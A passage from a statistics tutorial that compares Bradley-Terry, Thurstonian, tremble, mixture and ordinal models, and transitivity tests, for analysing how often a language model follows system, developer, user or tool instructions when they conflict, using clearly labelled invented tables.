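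With several pairs, the undecided replies also affect the estimated differences, because both models predict the most undecided replies between sources of similar strength. That assumption suits chess players, or a consumer who can hardly tell two drinks apart. A language model may leave a conflict undecided for other reasons, such as a habit of asking questions before it changes a file. Laddha and colleagues avoid the assumption by treating "no winner" as another competitor with its own fitted term. In their model, undecided replies become rarer as the two strengths rise together, whether or not the sources are evenly matched. This is also an assumption, but a plot of the share of undecided replies against the fitted strengths can check all three models. If none of the predicted patterns appears, it is safer to fit only the decided replies and report the undecided share for each pair alongside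 the results.

### Letting strengths vary by task and scenario

One set of strengths may not suit every kind of task. Laddha and colleagues compared placing an operator's instruction in the developer message with placing the same text, labelled as the operator's, in a user message. For gpt-oss-120b, using the developer message lowered the instruction's win rate by 14.2 percentage points when the task was to call a tool or write a file, but raised it by 25.5 points when the task was to order steps or decide on a restricted action. Over all tasks the change was only 4.5 points, so a pooled estimate would hide two large, opposite effects.

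A single column for task type can't capture differences between tasks, because it adds the same amount to both strengths and the amount cancels in the difference. Cattelan makes the same point about the age of a person choosing between universities, which can matter only if it changes the appeal of some universities more than others. The analyst therefore needs a separate adjustment for each source in each task type. With four sources and five task types, the model uses 15 free strengths to describe 30 win rates, and each strength is estimated from only a fifth of the data.

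Individual scenarios differ as well, and there are too many of them to give each one its own set of freely estimated strengths. A *random effect* handles this by assuming that the strengths vary from scenario to scenario around a common average:

$$u_{i,s} = u_i + U_{i,s}, \qquad U_{i,s} \sim N(0,\sigma_U^2).$$

Here $u_{i,s}$ is the strength of source $i$ in scenario $s$, and the fit estimates the spread $\sigma_U$ along with the averages. Mattos and Ramos use this form for people who each judge several pairs of items, and here each scenario corresponds to a person.

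The average strengths in this model describe a typical scenario, while the strengths in the basic model describe the whole collection of scenarios. If $\sigma_U$ is 1, an overall win rate of 65% corresponds to a difference of about 0.8 between two average strengths in this model, but a difference of 0.6 between two strengths in the basic one. Published strengths from the two models are therefore not comparable, even when both are fitted to the same replies.

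### Repeated samples of one scenario

The likelihood above treats every reply as independent, but researchers usually sample several replies to each prompt, and replies to the same prompt tend to agree. If the model chooses `/scratch/a` as the destination in one reply, it will probably choose it again in the next.

The *within-scenario correlation*, $\rho$, measures this. It is 0 if two replies to the same scenario are no more alike than replies to different scenarios, and 1 if they always agree. With $S$ scenarios and $m$ replies to each, the data carry as much information about a win rate as

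$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Sm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent replies. Suppose the 200 replies for one pair came from 40 scenarios with five replies each, and $\rho$ is 0.5. The denominator is 3, so the 200 replies are worth about 67. Near a win rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error grows from about 7 points either side to about 12.

More replies per scenario would hardly help, because 40 scenarios can never be worth more than 40/0.5, or 80, independent replies, however many replies each one gets. The same 200 replies would be worth 133 independent replies if spread evenly over 100 scenarios, and the full 200 if each came from a different scenario.

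The correlation may well be higher than 0.5. The interval quoted earlier for Qwen3-14B, 42.5% to 63.1%, is as wide as about 90 independent replies would give. Laddha and colleagues had three replies to each of 108 scenarios, some of them undecided, so the second and third replies seem to have added almost no information.

Resampling whole scenarios gives intervals that allow for this without an estimate of $\rho$. For a study with 40 scenarios, the procedure is:

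1. Draw 40 scenarios at random from the 40, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep all the replies to each drawn scenario together, including its replies for other pairs of sources, and count a scenario twice if it was drawn twice.
3. Refit the model to the new counts and record the differences in strength.
4. Repeat many times (Laddha and colleagues use 2,000 resamples for their win rates) and take the range that holds the middle 95% of each recorded difference.

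Some resamples may violate Ford's condition when a source rarely loses. Discarding them would remove the largest gaps and make the interval too short. The analyst can instead keep them and count an infinite gap as larger than every finite one. If more than 2.5% of the resamples give an infinite gap, the interval has no upper end, which is fair given the data.

Resampling scenarios changes only the intervals around the estimated strengths, whereas a random effect also changes the estimates. Resampling also depends on the scenarios being distinct. The authoring guide for WhoWins forbids templates because fifty variants of one template would effectively be a single item. If a benchmark generates its prompts from templates, the analyst should resample the templates.

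If all 1,200 replies in the invented table were independent, the difference of 0.60 between the system and developer strengths would have a standard error of 0.11, and the 95% interval for the system's win rate over the developer would run from about 59% to 70%. If they carried only as much information as 400 independent replies, the interval would run from about 55% to 73%. The system would still rank above the developer, but the lower end of the interval would be closer to 50%.

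### How the fixed strength changes the standard errors

Software usually prints a standard error beside each strength, and its size depends on which strength the analyst fixed. The standard errors below all come from the invented table, treated as 1,200 independent replies.

| Strength fixed at 0 | System | Developer | User | Tool | System minus developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 0.12 | 0.11 | none | 0.12 | 0.11 |
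| Tool | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.12 | none | 0.11 |
| Average of all four | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

With the user at 0, the figure beside "system" is the standard error of the difference between system and user. The user has no standard error because its strength is 0 by definition, however few replies it took part in. The last column stays the same throughout because a difference between two strengths doesn't depend on where zero is.

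If the reference item appears in few comparisons, the estimated strengths of all the other items will have wide intervals. Wu and colleagues show this with a survey in which 52 people made 750 comparisons among 21 online activities. The software used the first activity in the file, "Virtual Meeting", as the reference, but only eight comparisons involved it, so all the other activities had very wide intervals. When Wu and colleagues made the strengths sum to zero instead, "Virtual Meeting" had a wide interval and most of the others had narrow ones. They prove that this constraint gives the smallest possible total variance, and they recommend it. The same problem would arise in a conflict study that used saved memory as its reference after testing it in only a few scenarios.

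A Bayesian fit can produce an extreme version of the problem, because a wide prior fixes the overall level of the strengths only loosely. Mattos and Ramos estimated strengths for five brands of frozen pizza and obtained 95% intervals that were all more than five units wide and all overlapped. The intervals were wide because all five strengths could move up or down together. The ranking was much less uncertain than the intervals suggest, and the lowest brand had an average rank of 4.84 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.37.

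Combining two printed standard errors as if they were independent also gives the wrong standard error for a difference. With the user's strength fixed at 0, the system–developer difference would get a standard error of 0.16 instead of 0.11, because both estimates share the uncertainty about the user. Cattelan recommends *quasi-standard errors*, a method by Firth and de Menezes that adjusts the printed figures so that readers can combine them this way for any pair and get a good approximation. With only four sources, a paper can just as easily print all six differences with intervals from resampling, so readers don't need to know which strength was fixed.

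## Thurstonian and ordinal models of the same counts

Bradley-Terry uses the logistic curve to convert differences in strength into win rates, but the conflict counts don't require that curve. Thurstone's older model derives a slightly different curve from assumptions about how each choice is made. Ordinal models use only the order of the sources, without the distances between them. An analyst can fit several of these models to the invented table and see which conclusions hold across them.

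### Thurstone's fluctuating pulls

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone started from the fact that a person who compares the same two handwriting samples many times doesn't always prefer the same one. He supposed that each sample produces a reaction that varies each time, and that the person prefers whichever sample produces the stronger reaction.

In a conflict trial, the equivalent is a momentary *pull* for each instruction, with the reply following the instruction whose pull is larger. The pull of source $i$ has a normal distribution with mean $m_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, called its spread. The difference between two such pulls is also normal, and source $i$ wins whenever that difference is above zero. Tsukida and Gupta (2011), in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data*, give the resulting formula:

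$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_i-m_j}{s_{ij}}\right), \qquad s_{ij}^2 = \sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2-2\rho_{ij}\sigma_i\sigma_j.$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, $s_{ij}$ is the standard deviation of the difference, and $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between the two pulls. If both spreads are 1, source $i$'s mean is higher by 1, and the pulls are uncorrelated, then $s_{ij}$ is 1.41 and source $i$ wins 76% of the time. With the same means, a correlation of 0.5 reduces $s_{ij}$ to 1 and raises the win rate to 84%. Thurstone's example of a positive correlation is a judge in a generous mood, who sees more merit than usual in both samples.

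He did not specify what the fluctuating process is made of, and called the scale on which it varies "at best an artificial construct". Pulls need the same caution as latent strengths. Their variation comes partly from the random sampling of words and partly from differences between scenarios.

Thurstone treats the normal distribution as part of the scale's definition for a single observer, but as an assumption for a group of observers. He thought the assumption was safe unless strong prejudices for or against something in the samples split the group. Counts pooled over many scenarios are like judgments pooled over a group, and the opposite effects of task type in gpt-oss-120b show that such a split can occur.

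### How many spreads the counts can support

The full formula has more unknowns than the data can determine. Even with one source's mean as the zero point and its spread as the unit, the mean and spread of every other source are unknown, as are the correlations. Thurstone therefore defined several simpler cases. Case III sets all the correlations to zero, and Case V also makes all the spreads equal.

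| Version | Unknowns with four sources (six rates) | Unknowns with five sources (ten rates) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate correlation for every pair | 12 | 18 |
| One correlation shared by all pairs | 7 | 9 |
| Case III: no correlation, unequal spreads | 6 | 8 |
| Case V: no correlation, equal spreads | 3 | 4 |

With four sources, Case III has as many unknowns as there are rates, so it leaves no degrees of freedom for testing fit. It still can't reproduce a table in which the system usually beats the user, the user usually beats the tool, and the tool usually beats the system, because the means must have an order. Case V leaves three degrees of freedom, as Bradley-Terry does. With the five sources in the WhoWins benchmark, Case III would leave two.

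Case V is popular because it is easy to fit, but it assumes equal spreads. When spreads differ, the same win rate can correspond to different distances. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with three specimens in which B's spread is 1.5 times A's, and C's is 1.5 times B's. People prefer B to A in 71% of judgments and C to B in 71%, yet the distance from B to C is 1.5 times the distance from A to B. The same could happen with instruction sources if one source's instructions vary more in strength than another's, perhaps because they range from firm policies to stylistic hints.

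Thurstone warned that the assumption of equal spreads "should not be made without experimental test". His later paper, *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, gives a method for estimating the spreads and a criterion for choosing between Case III and Case V.

### Case V and Bradley-Terry on the invented table

Under Case V, $s_{ij}$ is the same for every pair and can serve as the unit, so the model becomes $P(i \text{ beats } j) = \Phi(m_i-m_j)$. Thurstone's fitting method needs only a table of the normal curve. The analyst converts each observed rate to the number of standard deviations that would produce it, so 64.5% becomes 0.37 and 90% becomes 1.28. Each source's mean is then the average of its four values, including a zero for the source against itself. With the user's mean set to 0, the invented table gives 0.72 for the system, 0.36 for the developer and −0.59 for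 the tool.

This method fails if one source wins every reply against another, because a 100% win rate converts to infinity. Tsukida and Gupta recommend maximum likelihood instead, which gives finite means whenever Ford's condition holds. For the invented table, maximum likelihood gives means of 0.73, 0.36, 0 and −0.59, almost the same as the first method.

| Conflict (invented data) | Observed | Bradley-Terry | Case V |
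|---|---|---|---|
| System against developer | 64.5% | 64.6% | 64.2% |
| System against user | 77.0% | 76.9% | 76.6% |
| System against tool | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.6% |
| Developer against user | 64.5% | 64.6% | 64.2% |
| Developer against tool | 83.0% | 83.1% | 83.0% |
| User against tool | 73.0% | 72.9% | 72.3% |

Case V fits slightly worse than Bradley-Terry, but its largest errors are under one percentage point. With 200 independent replies, the standard error of a 90% win rate is 2.1 points, so an error of 0.6 points there is well within sampling error. The table's counts are only about 1.09 times as probable under the fitted Bradley-Terry model as under Case V. If the table's rates were the true ones, a standard goodness-of-fit test would need roughly 12,000 independent decided replies per pair to have an 80% chance of rejecting Case V's normal curve.

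Bradley-Terry puts the system's strength at 1.20 and Case V puts it at 0.73, mostly because the models use different units. Bradley-Terry also follows from fluctuating pulls if each has a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, instead of a normal one. The difference between two such pulls is logistic, with a standard deviation of about 1.8, so Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, divides logistic estimates by 1.8 to compare them with normal ones. Camilli (1994), in *Origin of the Scaling Constant d = 1.7 in Item Response Theory*, explains the alternative divisor of 1.702, which minimises the largest gap between the logistic and normal curves and keeps them less than one percentage point apart.

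No single divisor converts Bradley-Terry strengths to Case V means exactly. Linacre, in *The Normal Cumulative Distribution Function*, reports that the right divisor rises from about 1.6 near a rate of 50% to 1.65 at 80%, 1.70 at 88% and 1.80 at 96%. The rates in the invented table are mostly in the lower part of that range, and a divisor of about 1.65 converts its strengths.

The curves separate at extreme rates, which can matter for untested pairs. Suppose one source beats a second in 90% of decided replies, and the second beats a third in 90%. Bradley-Terry predicts that the third will beat the first in about 1 reply in 82, while Case V predicts about 1 in 190. If the third source is text in a web page and the first is a system message, the choice of curve alone changes the estimated override rate by a factor of more than two. The only good remedy is to test that pair directly.

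Thurstone expected the data to single out one distribution, and reported that a rectangular distribution of reactions gives predictions far from the observed proportions. That result may rule out the rectangular distribution, but it doesn't distinguish the normal curve from the logistic on a table of this size. Fang and colleagues treat the normal and logistic models as members of one family, and mention recent work by Song and others that leaves the curve unspecified.

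### What pairs fix when the spreads are free

If each pair can have its own standard deviation $s_{ij}$, the win rates determine much less. Because $s_{ij}$ is positive, the sign of $m_i-m_j$ alone decides whether the win rate is above or below one half. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) states this for a class of choice models that divide the difference in utility by a pair-specific quantity. If the system wins a true majority against the developer, it has the higher mean, whatever the spreads and correlations are. The majorities in a complete table therefore fix the order of the means.

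The win rates don't determine the distances between the means. A win rate of 64.5% shows only that the distance is 0.37 times $s_{ij}$, and doubling both the distance and $s_{ij}$ leaves the rate unchanged. The table below gives two sets of distances and spreads for the invented data. Each set reproduces all six rates, apart from rounding, and can arise from four correlated normal pulls.

| Conflict | Observed | Distance, set X | $s_{ij}$, set X | Distance, set Y | $s_{ij}$, set Y |
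|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System against developer | 64.5% | 1.0 | 2.69 | 1.6 | 4.30 |
| System against user | 77.0% | 2.0 | 2.71 | 2.8 | 3.79 |
| System against tool | 90.0% | 4.0 | 3.12 | 4.0 | 3.12 |
| Developer against user | 64.5% | 1.0 | 2.69 | 1.2 | 3.23 |
| Developer against tool | 83.0% | 3.0 | 3.14 | 2.4 | 2.52 |
| User against tool | 73.0% | 2.0 | 3.26 | 1.2 | 1.96 |

In set X, the step from user to tool is twice as large as either of the others. In set Y, the largest step is between system and developer. An analyst could therefore use the same counts to conclude from set X that this model "barely distinguishes system from developer but sharply demotes tools", or to conclude nearly the reverse from set Y.

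Set Y's means predict every rate to within about one point even when the pulls are uncorrelated, with spreads of 3.1 for the system, 2.5 for the developer, 2.0 for the user and 0 for the tool. Case III therefore also leaves these distances very uncertain at 200 replies per pair, and it has no test of fit with four sources.

The trade is limited because the spreads of the differences must satisfy the triangle inequality. Putting the system 2 above the developer, with steps of 1 below that, would require an $s_{ij}$ of 5.38 between system and developer. The two spreads linking them through the tool would be 3.12 and 2.10, which add up to only 5.22, so no set of normal pulls could produce that spacing.

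Knowing every $s_{ij}$ would still not determine the spread of each source. In Cattelan's three-item example, every difference has variance 2 whether the pulls are uncorrelated with variance 1, or have variances 0.75, 1.5 and 1.25 with two pairs correlated. The counts therefore cannot confirm Case V's assumption of equal spreads and uncorrelated pulls. They can test whether one common $s_{ij}$ fits every pair, and in the invented table it does. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that infinitely many combinations of means and correlations produce the same pairwise rates.

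### A strict order with slips

OpenAI's policy ranks the sources but assigns no distances, so a model that had learned it might be expected to behave differently from either fitted curve. It would apply the same strict order in every conflict and occasionally make a mistake. In the simplest version, the mistake rate $\varepsilon$ is the same for every pair:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = 1-\varepsilon \quad \text{whenever } i \text{ ranks above } j.$$

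Economists call this the *tremble model*. Fitting it means choosing the order that agrees with the most replies and then counting the disagreements. For the invented table, the best order is system, developer, user, tool, which agrees with 904 of the 1,200 replies. The estimated slip rate is 24.7%, so the model predicts that the higher source will win 75.3% of replies in every row, or 150.7 out of 200.

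| Conflict (invented data) | Observed wins | Predicted wins | Contribution to chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| System against developer | 129 | 150.7 | 12.6 |
| System against user | 154 | 150.7 | 0.3 |
| System against tool | 180 | 150.7 | 23.2 |
| Developer against user | 129 | 150.7 | 12.6 |
| Developer against tool | 166 | 150.7 | 6.3 |
| User against tool | 146 | 150.7 | 0.6 |

The total is 55.6. With six rates and one fitted slip rate, there are 5 degrees of freedom, and a correct model would give a total above 11.1 only one time in twenty, so the fit fails badly. It would still fail if the 1,200 replies carried only as much information as 400 independent ones, because the total would then be about 18.5.

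The order is right, because every majority in the table agrees with it. The test rejects only the claim that slips are equally common everywhere. Readers can easily miss this distinction when a paper reports that a "strict hierarchy" does not fit.

The model might overlook some instructions in tool results, which would justify a separate slip rate for conflicts with a tool. Adding one reduces chi-square to 29.5 on 4 degrees of freedom, which is still far too high for the rule to fit. The separate rate can't explain why the system's win rate against the tool is 17 points above the user's.

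The model fits much better if the slip rate depends on how many ranks apart the two sources are. Replies go against the order 32.7% of the time when the sources are one rank apart, 20% when they are two apart, and 10% when they are three apart (system against tool). Chi-square is 6.6 on 3 degrees of freedom, below the usual cutoff of 7.8. Bradley-Terry also estimates three numbers and fits much more closely, with a chi-square under 0.1. But the counts don't rule out a model in which only ranks matter and neighbouring ranks are easier to confuse.

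*Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) lists both the tremble model and the Thurstonian model as special cases of a formula by He and Natenzon, which divides the difference between two options' utilities by a measure of the distance between the options. If $s_{ij}$ grows in proportion to the distance between the means, the ratio of that distance to $s_{ij}$ is the same for every pair, and so is the win rate. A constant slip rate and a smooth scale of pulls can therefore come from the same formula, with different assumptions about the spreads.

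### A mixture of orders

In the tremble model there is one order and the replies sometimes depart from it. A *mixture of orders* has no slips at all. Each reply follows some strict order of the sources perfectly, but the order varies from reply to reply. Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues (2017), in *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows*, define the win rate in such a model as the total probability of the orders that rank one option above the other:

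$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sum_{R\,:\, i \text{ above } j \text{ in } R} P(R).$$

Four sources have 24 possible orders. The following mixture needs only seven of them to reproduce the invented table exactly.

| Order, highest source first | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| System, developer, user, tool | 35% |
| User, developer, system, tool | 13% |
| System, user, developer, tool | 12.5% |
| Developer, system, user, tool | 12.5% |
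| System, developer, tool, user | 10% |
| Tool, user, developer, system | 10% |
| System, tool, developer, user | 7% |

The tool outranks the system only in the order that begins with the tool, and that order's 10% share matches the observed rate. The developer outranks the system in three orders, with shares of 13%, 12.5% and 10%, which add up to the observed 35.5%. The intended order governs only about a third of the replies, although it agrees with every majority. Other sets of shares fit equally well, including one in which the intended order governs 52% of the replies.

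Every Thurstonian model implies a mixture of this kind. If all four sources had a pull in each reply, sorting the pulls would give an order, and the distribution of pulls would determine how common each order is. The mixture does not assume normal curves or numerical distances, but it has up to 23 free weights for six rates. It also allows cycles. If a third of replies rank three sources A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each at a rate of two thirds.

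A mixture can still fail, because the rates for different pairs must be compatible with one set of weights. Davis-Stober and colleagues describe the compatible tables as a many-sided solid with one corner for each strict order. For eight options, the solid has 40,320 corners and at least 488,602,996 faces, each of which imposes a condition on the rates. Complete lists of the faces exist only for up to seven options. Their paper also describes the solid more compactly, as flows through a network. An analyst can use the full list for four or five sources, but a test on the twelve privilege levels of the many-tier benchmark by Zhang and colleagues would need something like the network method.

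A mixture can describe a collection in which a language model puts the user first for formatting requests and the system first for restricted actions. But if the model's order changes with the task, which the analyst can observe, fitting each task separately will be more informative than estimating the mixture's unlabelled weights.

### Graded outcomes

All the models so far use a single winner from each reply, but some replies follow an instruction only partly. In the field-name conflict, a reply might use camelCase for nine fields and kebab-case for one. An analyst could grade it on a five-point scale: fully A, mostly A, mixed, mostly B, fully B.

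*Ordinal regression* uses these grades without assuming that they are evenly spaced. Number them from 1, where the reply fully follows source $j$, to 5, where it fully follows source $i$. The cumulative-logit model that Agresti describes is then

$$\ln\frac{P(Y\le g)}{P(Y>g)} = \tau_g-(u_i-u_j), \qquad g=1,2,3,4.$$

The thresholds $\tau_1<\tau_2<\tau_3<\tau_4$ divide an unobserved scale into the five grades. The grade must not depend on which source the analyst calls $i$, so the thresholds are symmetric, with $\tau_1=-\tau_4$ and $\tau_2=-\tau_3$, and only two need estimating. The formula reduces to Bradley-Terry with two grades and to Rao and Kupper's model for ties with three. Replacing the logistic curve with the normal one gives the Thurstonian version.

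Suppose the system is 0.6 above the developer, as in the Bradley-Terry fit, and the thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. These thresholds are invented too, because the example table contains no grades to estimate them from.

| Grade | Chance of this grade or a lower one | Chance of this grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1, fully developer | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| 2, mostly developer | 25.0% | 14.1% |
| 3, mixed | 47.5% | 22.5% |
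| 4, mostly system | 71.1% | 23.6% |
| 5, fully system | 100% | 28.9% |

The strength difference has the same meaning at each level. The odds of a reply that fully follows the system are $e^{2\times0.6}$, or 3.3, times the odds of one that fully follows the developer. The ratio is the same for replies that at least mostly follow each source. If real grades gave a ratio of 3 for "at least mostly" and 10 for "fully", a single strength difference could not fit both.

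Agresti also describes an *adjacent-categories* model, which applies the logit to each pair of neighbouring grades. With five grades, if "mostly system" is 3 times as common as "mostly developer", this model predicts that "fully system" is 9 times as common as "fully developer". Its three-grade version is Davidson's model for ties.

Agresti fitted both models to a test in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon on a seven-point scale. The misfit statistic was 49.8 for the cumulative-logit model, 48.2 for the adjacent-categories model, and 54.8 for the cumulative model with a normal curve, each on 53 degrees of freedom. All three fitted well and ranked the same ribbon first and the same one last. As with the invented table, the choice of curve made little practical difference.

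Grades give more chances to detect misfit. With four sources and five grades, 19 degrees of freedom remain after fitting, compared with three for simple wins. But the gain in precision can be small. In Cattelan's example, 303 students compared six universities in pairs and could answer "no preference". Adding that third outcome to the model changed London's estimated lead over Stockholm from 0.982 to 0.998 and its standard error from 0.045 to 0.043.

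The model also requires the grades to form a single scale from one source to the other. Refusals and clarifying questions fall outside that scale, so the analyst has to count them separately instead of calling them "mixed". If the language model chose a style afresh for each of ten fields, with a 64.5% chance of camelCase each time, only about 1% of replies would be camelCase throughout. Many "mostly system" grades would then reflect ten separate choices rather than one moderate preference. A judge who avoids the extreme grades will also produce different thresholds from one who uses them freely, so two judges may need separate thresholds even if their rankings agree.

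### Matching the model to the question

An analyst who only wants to know which source usually prevails can rank the sources by which one wins most of the conflicts in each pair, with intervals that account for repeated scenarios. This order doesn't depend on the shape of the curve or on equal spreads. Predicting the outcome for an untested pair still requires a distance model.

Bradley-Terry is the sensible default here, mainly for convenience. Mattos and Ramos chose it over Case V for their software because the estimates are nearly identical, but Bradley-Terry has a simpler formula and more extensions. Case V is a useful second fit. If a conclusion about an extreme rate differs between the two models, it depends on the choice of curve, and the analyst needs more replies for that pair. Case III can be tested only with five or more sources, and even then the analyst should have a reason to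 expect unequal spreads, such as one source whose instructions vary far more in firmness than the rest.

The tremble model is worth including in any study that claims a language model follows a fixed rule, even though it will often fail. Its prediction of equal error rates is specific enough to test, and the rows where it fails show where the supposed rule is weakest. A mixture of orders is more useful when a distance model has failed and the analyst wants to know whether any collection of strict orders could explain the rates.

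Ordinal regression needs graded compliance data, which most conflict studies don't record. It makes sense when partial compliance is common and a program can grade it, for example by counting correctly named fields. When the task forces a choice, such as which tool to call first, no responses would fall in the intermediate grades.

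## Testing whether the outcomes follow one order

A Bradley-Terry fit returns a ranking even when the outcomes don't follow one, so a reader can't detect a cycle from the strengths alone. In the earlier example of a cycle, the system beats the user in 77% of decided replies, the user beats the tool in 73%, and the tool beats the system in 60%. With 200 decided replies per pair, the fit ranks the system first, 0.28 above the user, and puts the user 0.12 above the tool. Those strengths imply that the system should win 60% of its conflicts with the tool, but it won 40%.

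Majorities that form an order aren't strong evidence either. Four sources make six pairs, and the majority in each pair can go either way, so there are 2⁶, or 64, possible patterns. Only 24 of them are consistent with an order, one for each way of ranking four sources (*Is Complexity the Problem?* gives the general count). If each majority were a coin flip, the majorities would still form an order 37.5% of the time. With three sources the figure is 75% (6 of 8 patterns), and with the five sources in WhoWins it is 12% (120 of 1,024).

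Outcomes that follow one order are less likely to be luck if the analyst wrote down the expected order before looking at the data, because only one of the 64 patterns agrees with OpenAI's order in every pair.

### Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

Testing for a single order requires stating exactly what an order implies for the win rates. Let $p_{AB}$ be the rate at which A beats B, and suppose that $p_{AB}$ and $p_{BC}$ are both at least 1/2. The usual conditions each set a minimum for $p_{AC}$, and they range from loose to strict.

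| Transitivity | Requirement on $p_{AC}$ | Models that guarantee it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | At least one half | Any model with one mean per source and a positive spread for each pair |
| Moderate | Above the smaller of $p_{AB}$ and $p_{BC}$, or equal to both | Thurstonian models with unequal spreads or correlated normal pulls |
| Strong | At least the larger of $p_{AB}$ and $p_{BC}$ | Bradley-Terry, Case V, a strict order with one slip rate |

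Strong transitivity follows from placing the sources on a single line. If A is above B and B is above C, then A is further from C than from B, so A should beat C at least as often as it beats B. Conversely, according to *Is Complexity the Problem?*, any complete table that satisfies strong transitivity fits, apart from ties, a model in which each source has a strength, and its win rate rises with its own strength and falls with its rival's. Bradley-Terry also requires the win rate to depend only on the difference between the two strengths and specifies the curve relating them, so its logits must sum to zero around every loop.

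The moderate condition allows some pairs to be noisier than others. Extra noise between A and C moves their rate towards one half, but the rate can't fall below both of the others if the spreads satisfy the triangle inequality, as they do for normal pulls. Without that limit on the spreads, only weak transitivity still holds. A mixture of orders guarantees none of the three conditions.

The rates below are also invented.

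| A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | Strictest condition met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 90.3% | Bradley-Terry |
| 70% | 80% | 85% | Strong |
| 70% | 80% | 75% | Moderate |
| 70% | 80% | 60% | Weak |
| 70% | 80% | 40% | None |

In the main invented table, all four sets of three sources satisfy strong transitivity.

### Testing the fit of Bradley-Terry

The standard test compares the observed rates $\hat p_{ij}$ with the fitted rates $p_{ij}$:

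$$X^2 = \sum_{i<j} \frac{n_{ij}\,(\hat p_{ij}-p_{ij})^2}{p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})},$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of decided replies for the pair. With six pairs and three free strengths, $X^2$ has three degrees of freedom, and a correct model gives a value above 7.8 only one time in twenty. The invented table gives less than 0.1.

The discussion of fitting included an altered version of the table, with the same fitted strengths but three counts that differ by 20 replies. For that version, $X^2$ rises to about 28. Even if the 1,200 replies carried only as much information as 400 independent ones, $X^2$ would be about 9.4, and the test would still reject the Bradley-Terry model.

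Although the altered table is rejected, every majority in it still agrees with the order system, developer, user, tool. The table fails because the distances between strengths don't add up. The system beats the developer in 74.5% of replies and the developer beats the user in 74.5%, so the system should beat the user more often than that, but it does so in only 67%. These rates violate strong and moderate transitivity but not weak transitivity. An analyst can still report the order, but shouldn't use the strengths to predict the outcome for an untested pair.

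Passing the test is also limited evidence, because the test will often miss small departures. With 200 independent replies per pair, it has an 80% chance of detecting this pattern only if the pattern shifts each of the three rates by about six percentage points.

Repeated replies to the same scenario cause the opposite problem: they inflate $X^2$ and make false rejections more common. To correct for this, the analyst can sum the logits around each of three independent loops, resample whole scenarios to estimate how the sums vary together, and test whether all three sums are zero, again with three degrees of freedom.

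Makur and Singh (2024) study the same question for larger collections in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Bradley-Terry-Luce is another name for Bradley-Terry). They measure the distance from a table of true win rates to the nearest table that a Bradley-Terry model could produce, essentially by squaring the differences between entries, adding them and taking the square root. A good test should accept tables at distance zero and reject those beyond some threshold. *Minimax* means that they judge a test by its worst error rate over all such tables. When researchers compare every pair of $n$ items $k$ times, the smallest workable threshold shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{nk}$.

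Quadrupling the replies per pair therefore halves the smallest departure that a test can reliably detect. Adding items also helps, even with only a few comparisons per pair. A priority study usually has few sources and many replies per pair, so the chi-square approximation is adequate if the replies are independent. The scaling law leaves out the constant, so it doesn't give a cutoff for four sources and 200 replies. Makur and Singh set the cutoff in their experiments from the data, using a permutation test.

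They also point out that Bradley-Terry can't represent a home team's advantage. The equivalent in a prompt is an advantage for whichever instruction comes first, and it can make the model fit badly even when the sources have a stable order.

### A test that can support an order

Most tests of transitivity assume that it holds and look for a violation. Failing to find one may only mean that the study was small. Suppose three sources form a real cycle in which each wins 60% of its conflicts with the next, and an analyst collects 50 independent replies per pair. In a one-sided binomial test at the 5% level, a majority is significant if the winner takes at least 32 replies. Each majority has about a one-in-three chance of being significant, and all three will be significant in fewer than 4% of studies, so the analyst would miss the cycle more than 96% of the time.

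*A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) reverses the assumption by making the failure of weak transitivity the null hypothesis, so rejecting the null is positive evidence for an order.

For three sources $i$, $j$ and $k$, the test uses the observed rates in a circle: $i$ over $j$, $j$ over $k$, and $k$ over $i$. If none of the three true rates is below one half, or none is above it, the sources violate weak transitivity (unless all three are exactly one half). With $n$ replies per pair, the cost of moving an observed rate $x$ to one half is

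$$d(x)=2n\left[x\ln(2x)+(1-x)\ln(2(1-x))\right],$$

which is twice the resulting loss in log-likelihood. The test adds up the cost of raising every rate below one half, then the cost of lowering every rate above it, and keeps the smaller total. The statistic $T$ is the smallest such total over all sets of three sources. It measures how much the data resist the nearest cycle.

In the invented table, the rates for system over developer, developer over user, and user over system are 64.5%, 64.5% and 23%. Raising the 23% to one half gives 61.5. Lowering the other two to one half gives 17.1 each, and their sum, taken before rounding, is 34.1, the smaller total. The other three sets of sources give 61.0, 105.5 and 112.0, so $T$ is the smallest of the four values, 34.1. This exceeds Toyoda's cutoffs of 4.23 at the 5% level and 7.29 at the 1% level, so the test rejects the hypothesis that no order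 exists. For the altered table, $T$ is 23.6, which supports an order even though Bradley-Terry doesn't fit.

The cutoff $c$ comes from the intransitive case that looks most like an order. Suppose the system and developer are exactly even, as are the developer and user, but the user always beats the system. In a large sample, chance tilts each even pair one way or the other. Both tilt towards the cycle in a quarter of studies, and then $T$ is 0. One tilts against it in half of them, and both do in the remaining quarter. The chance of wrongly declaring an order is therefore

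$$\tfrac12 P(\chi^2_1>c)+\tfrac14 P(\chi^2_2>c),$$

which is 5% at $c=4.23$. Toyoda proves that this is the limiting worst case over all intransitive tables as $n$ grows, and that it doesn't depend on the number of items. If the true table is transitive and far enough from every intransitive one, the chance of missing the order falls to zero.

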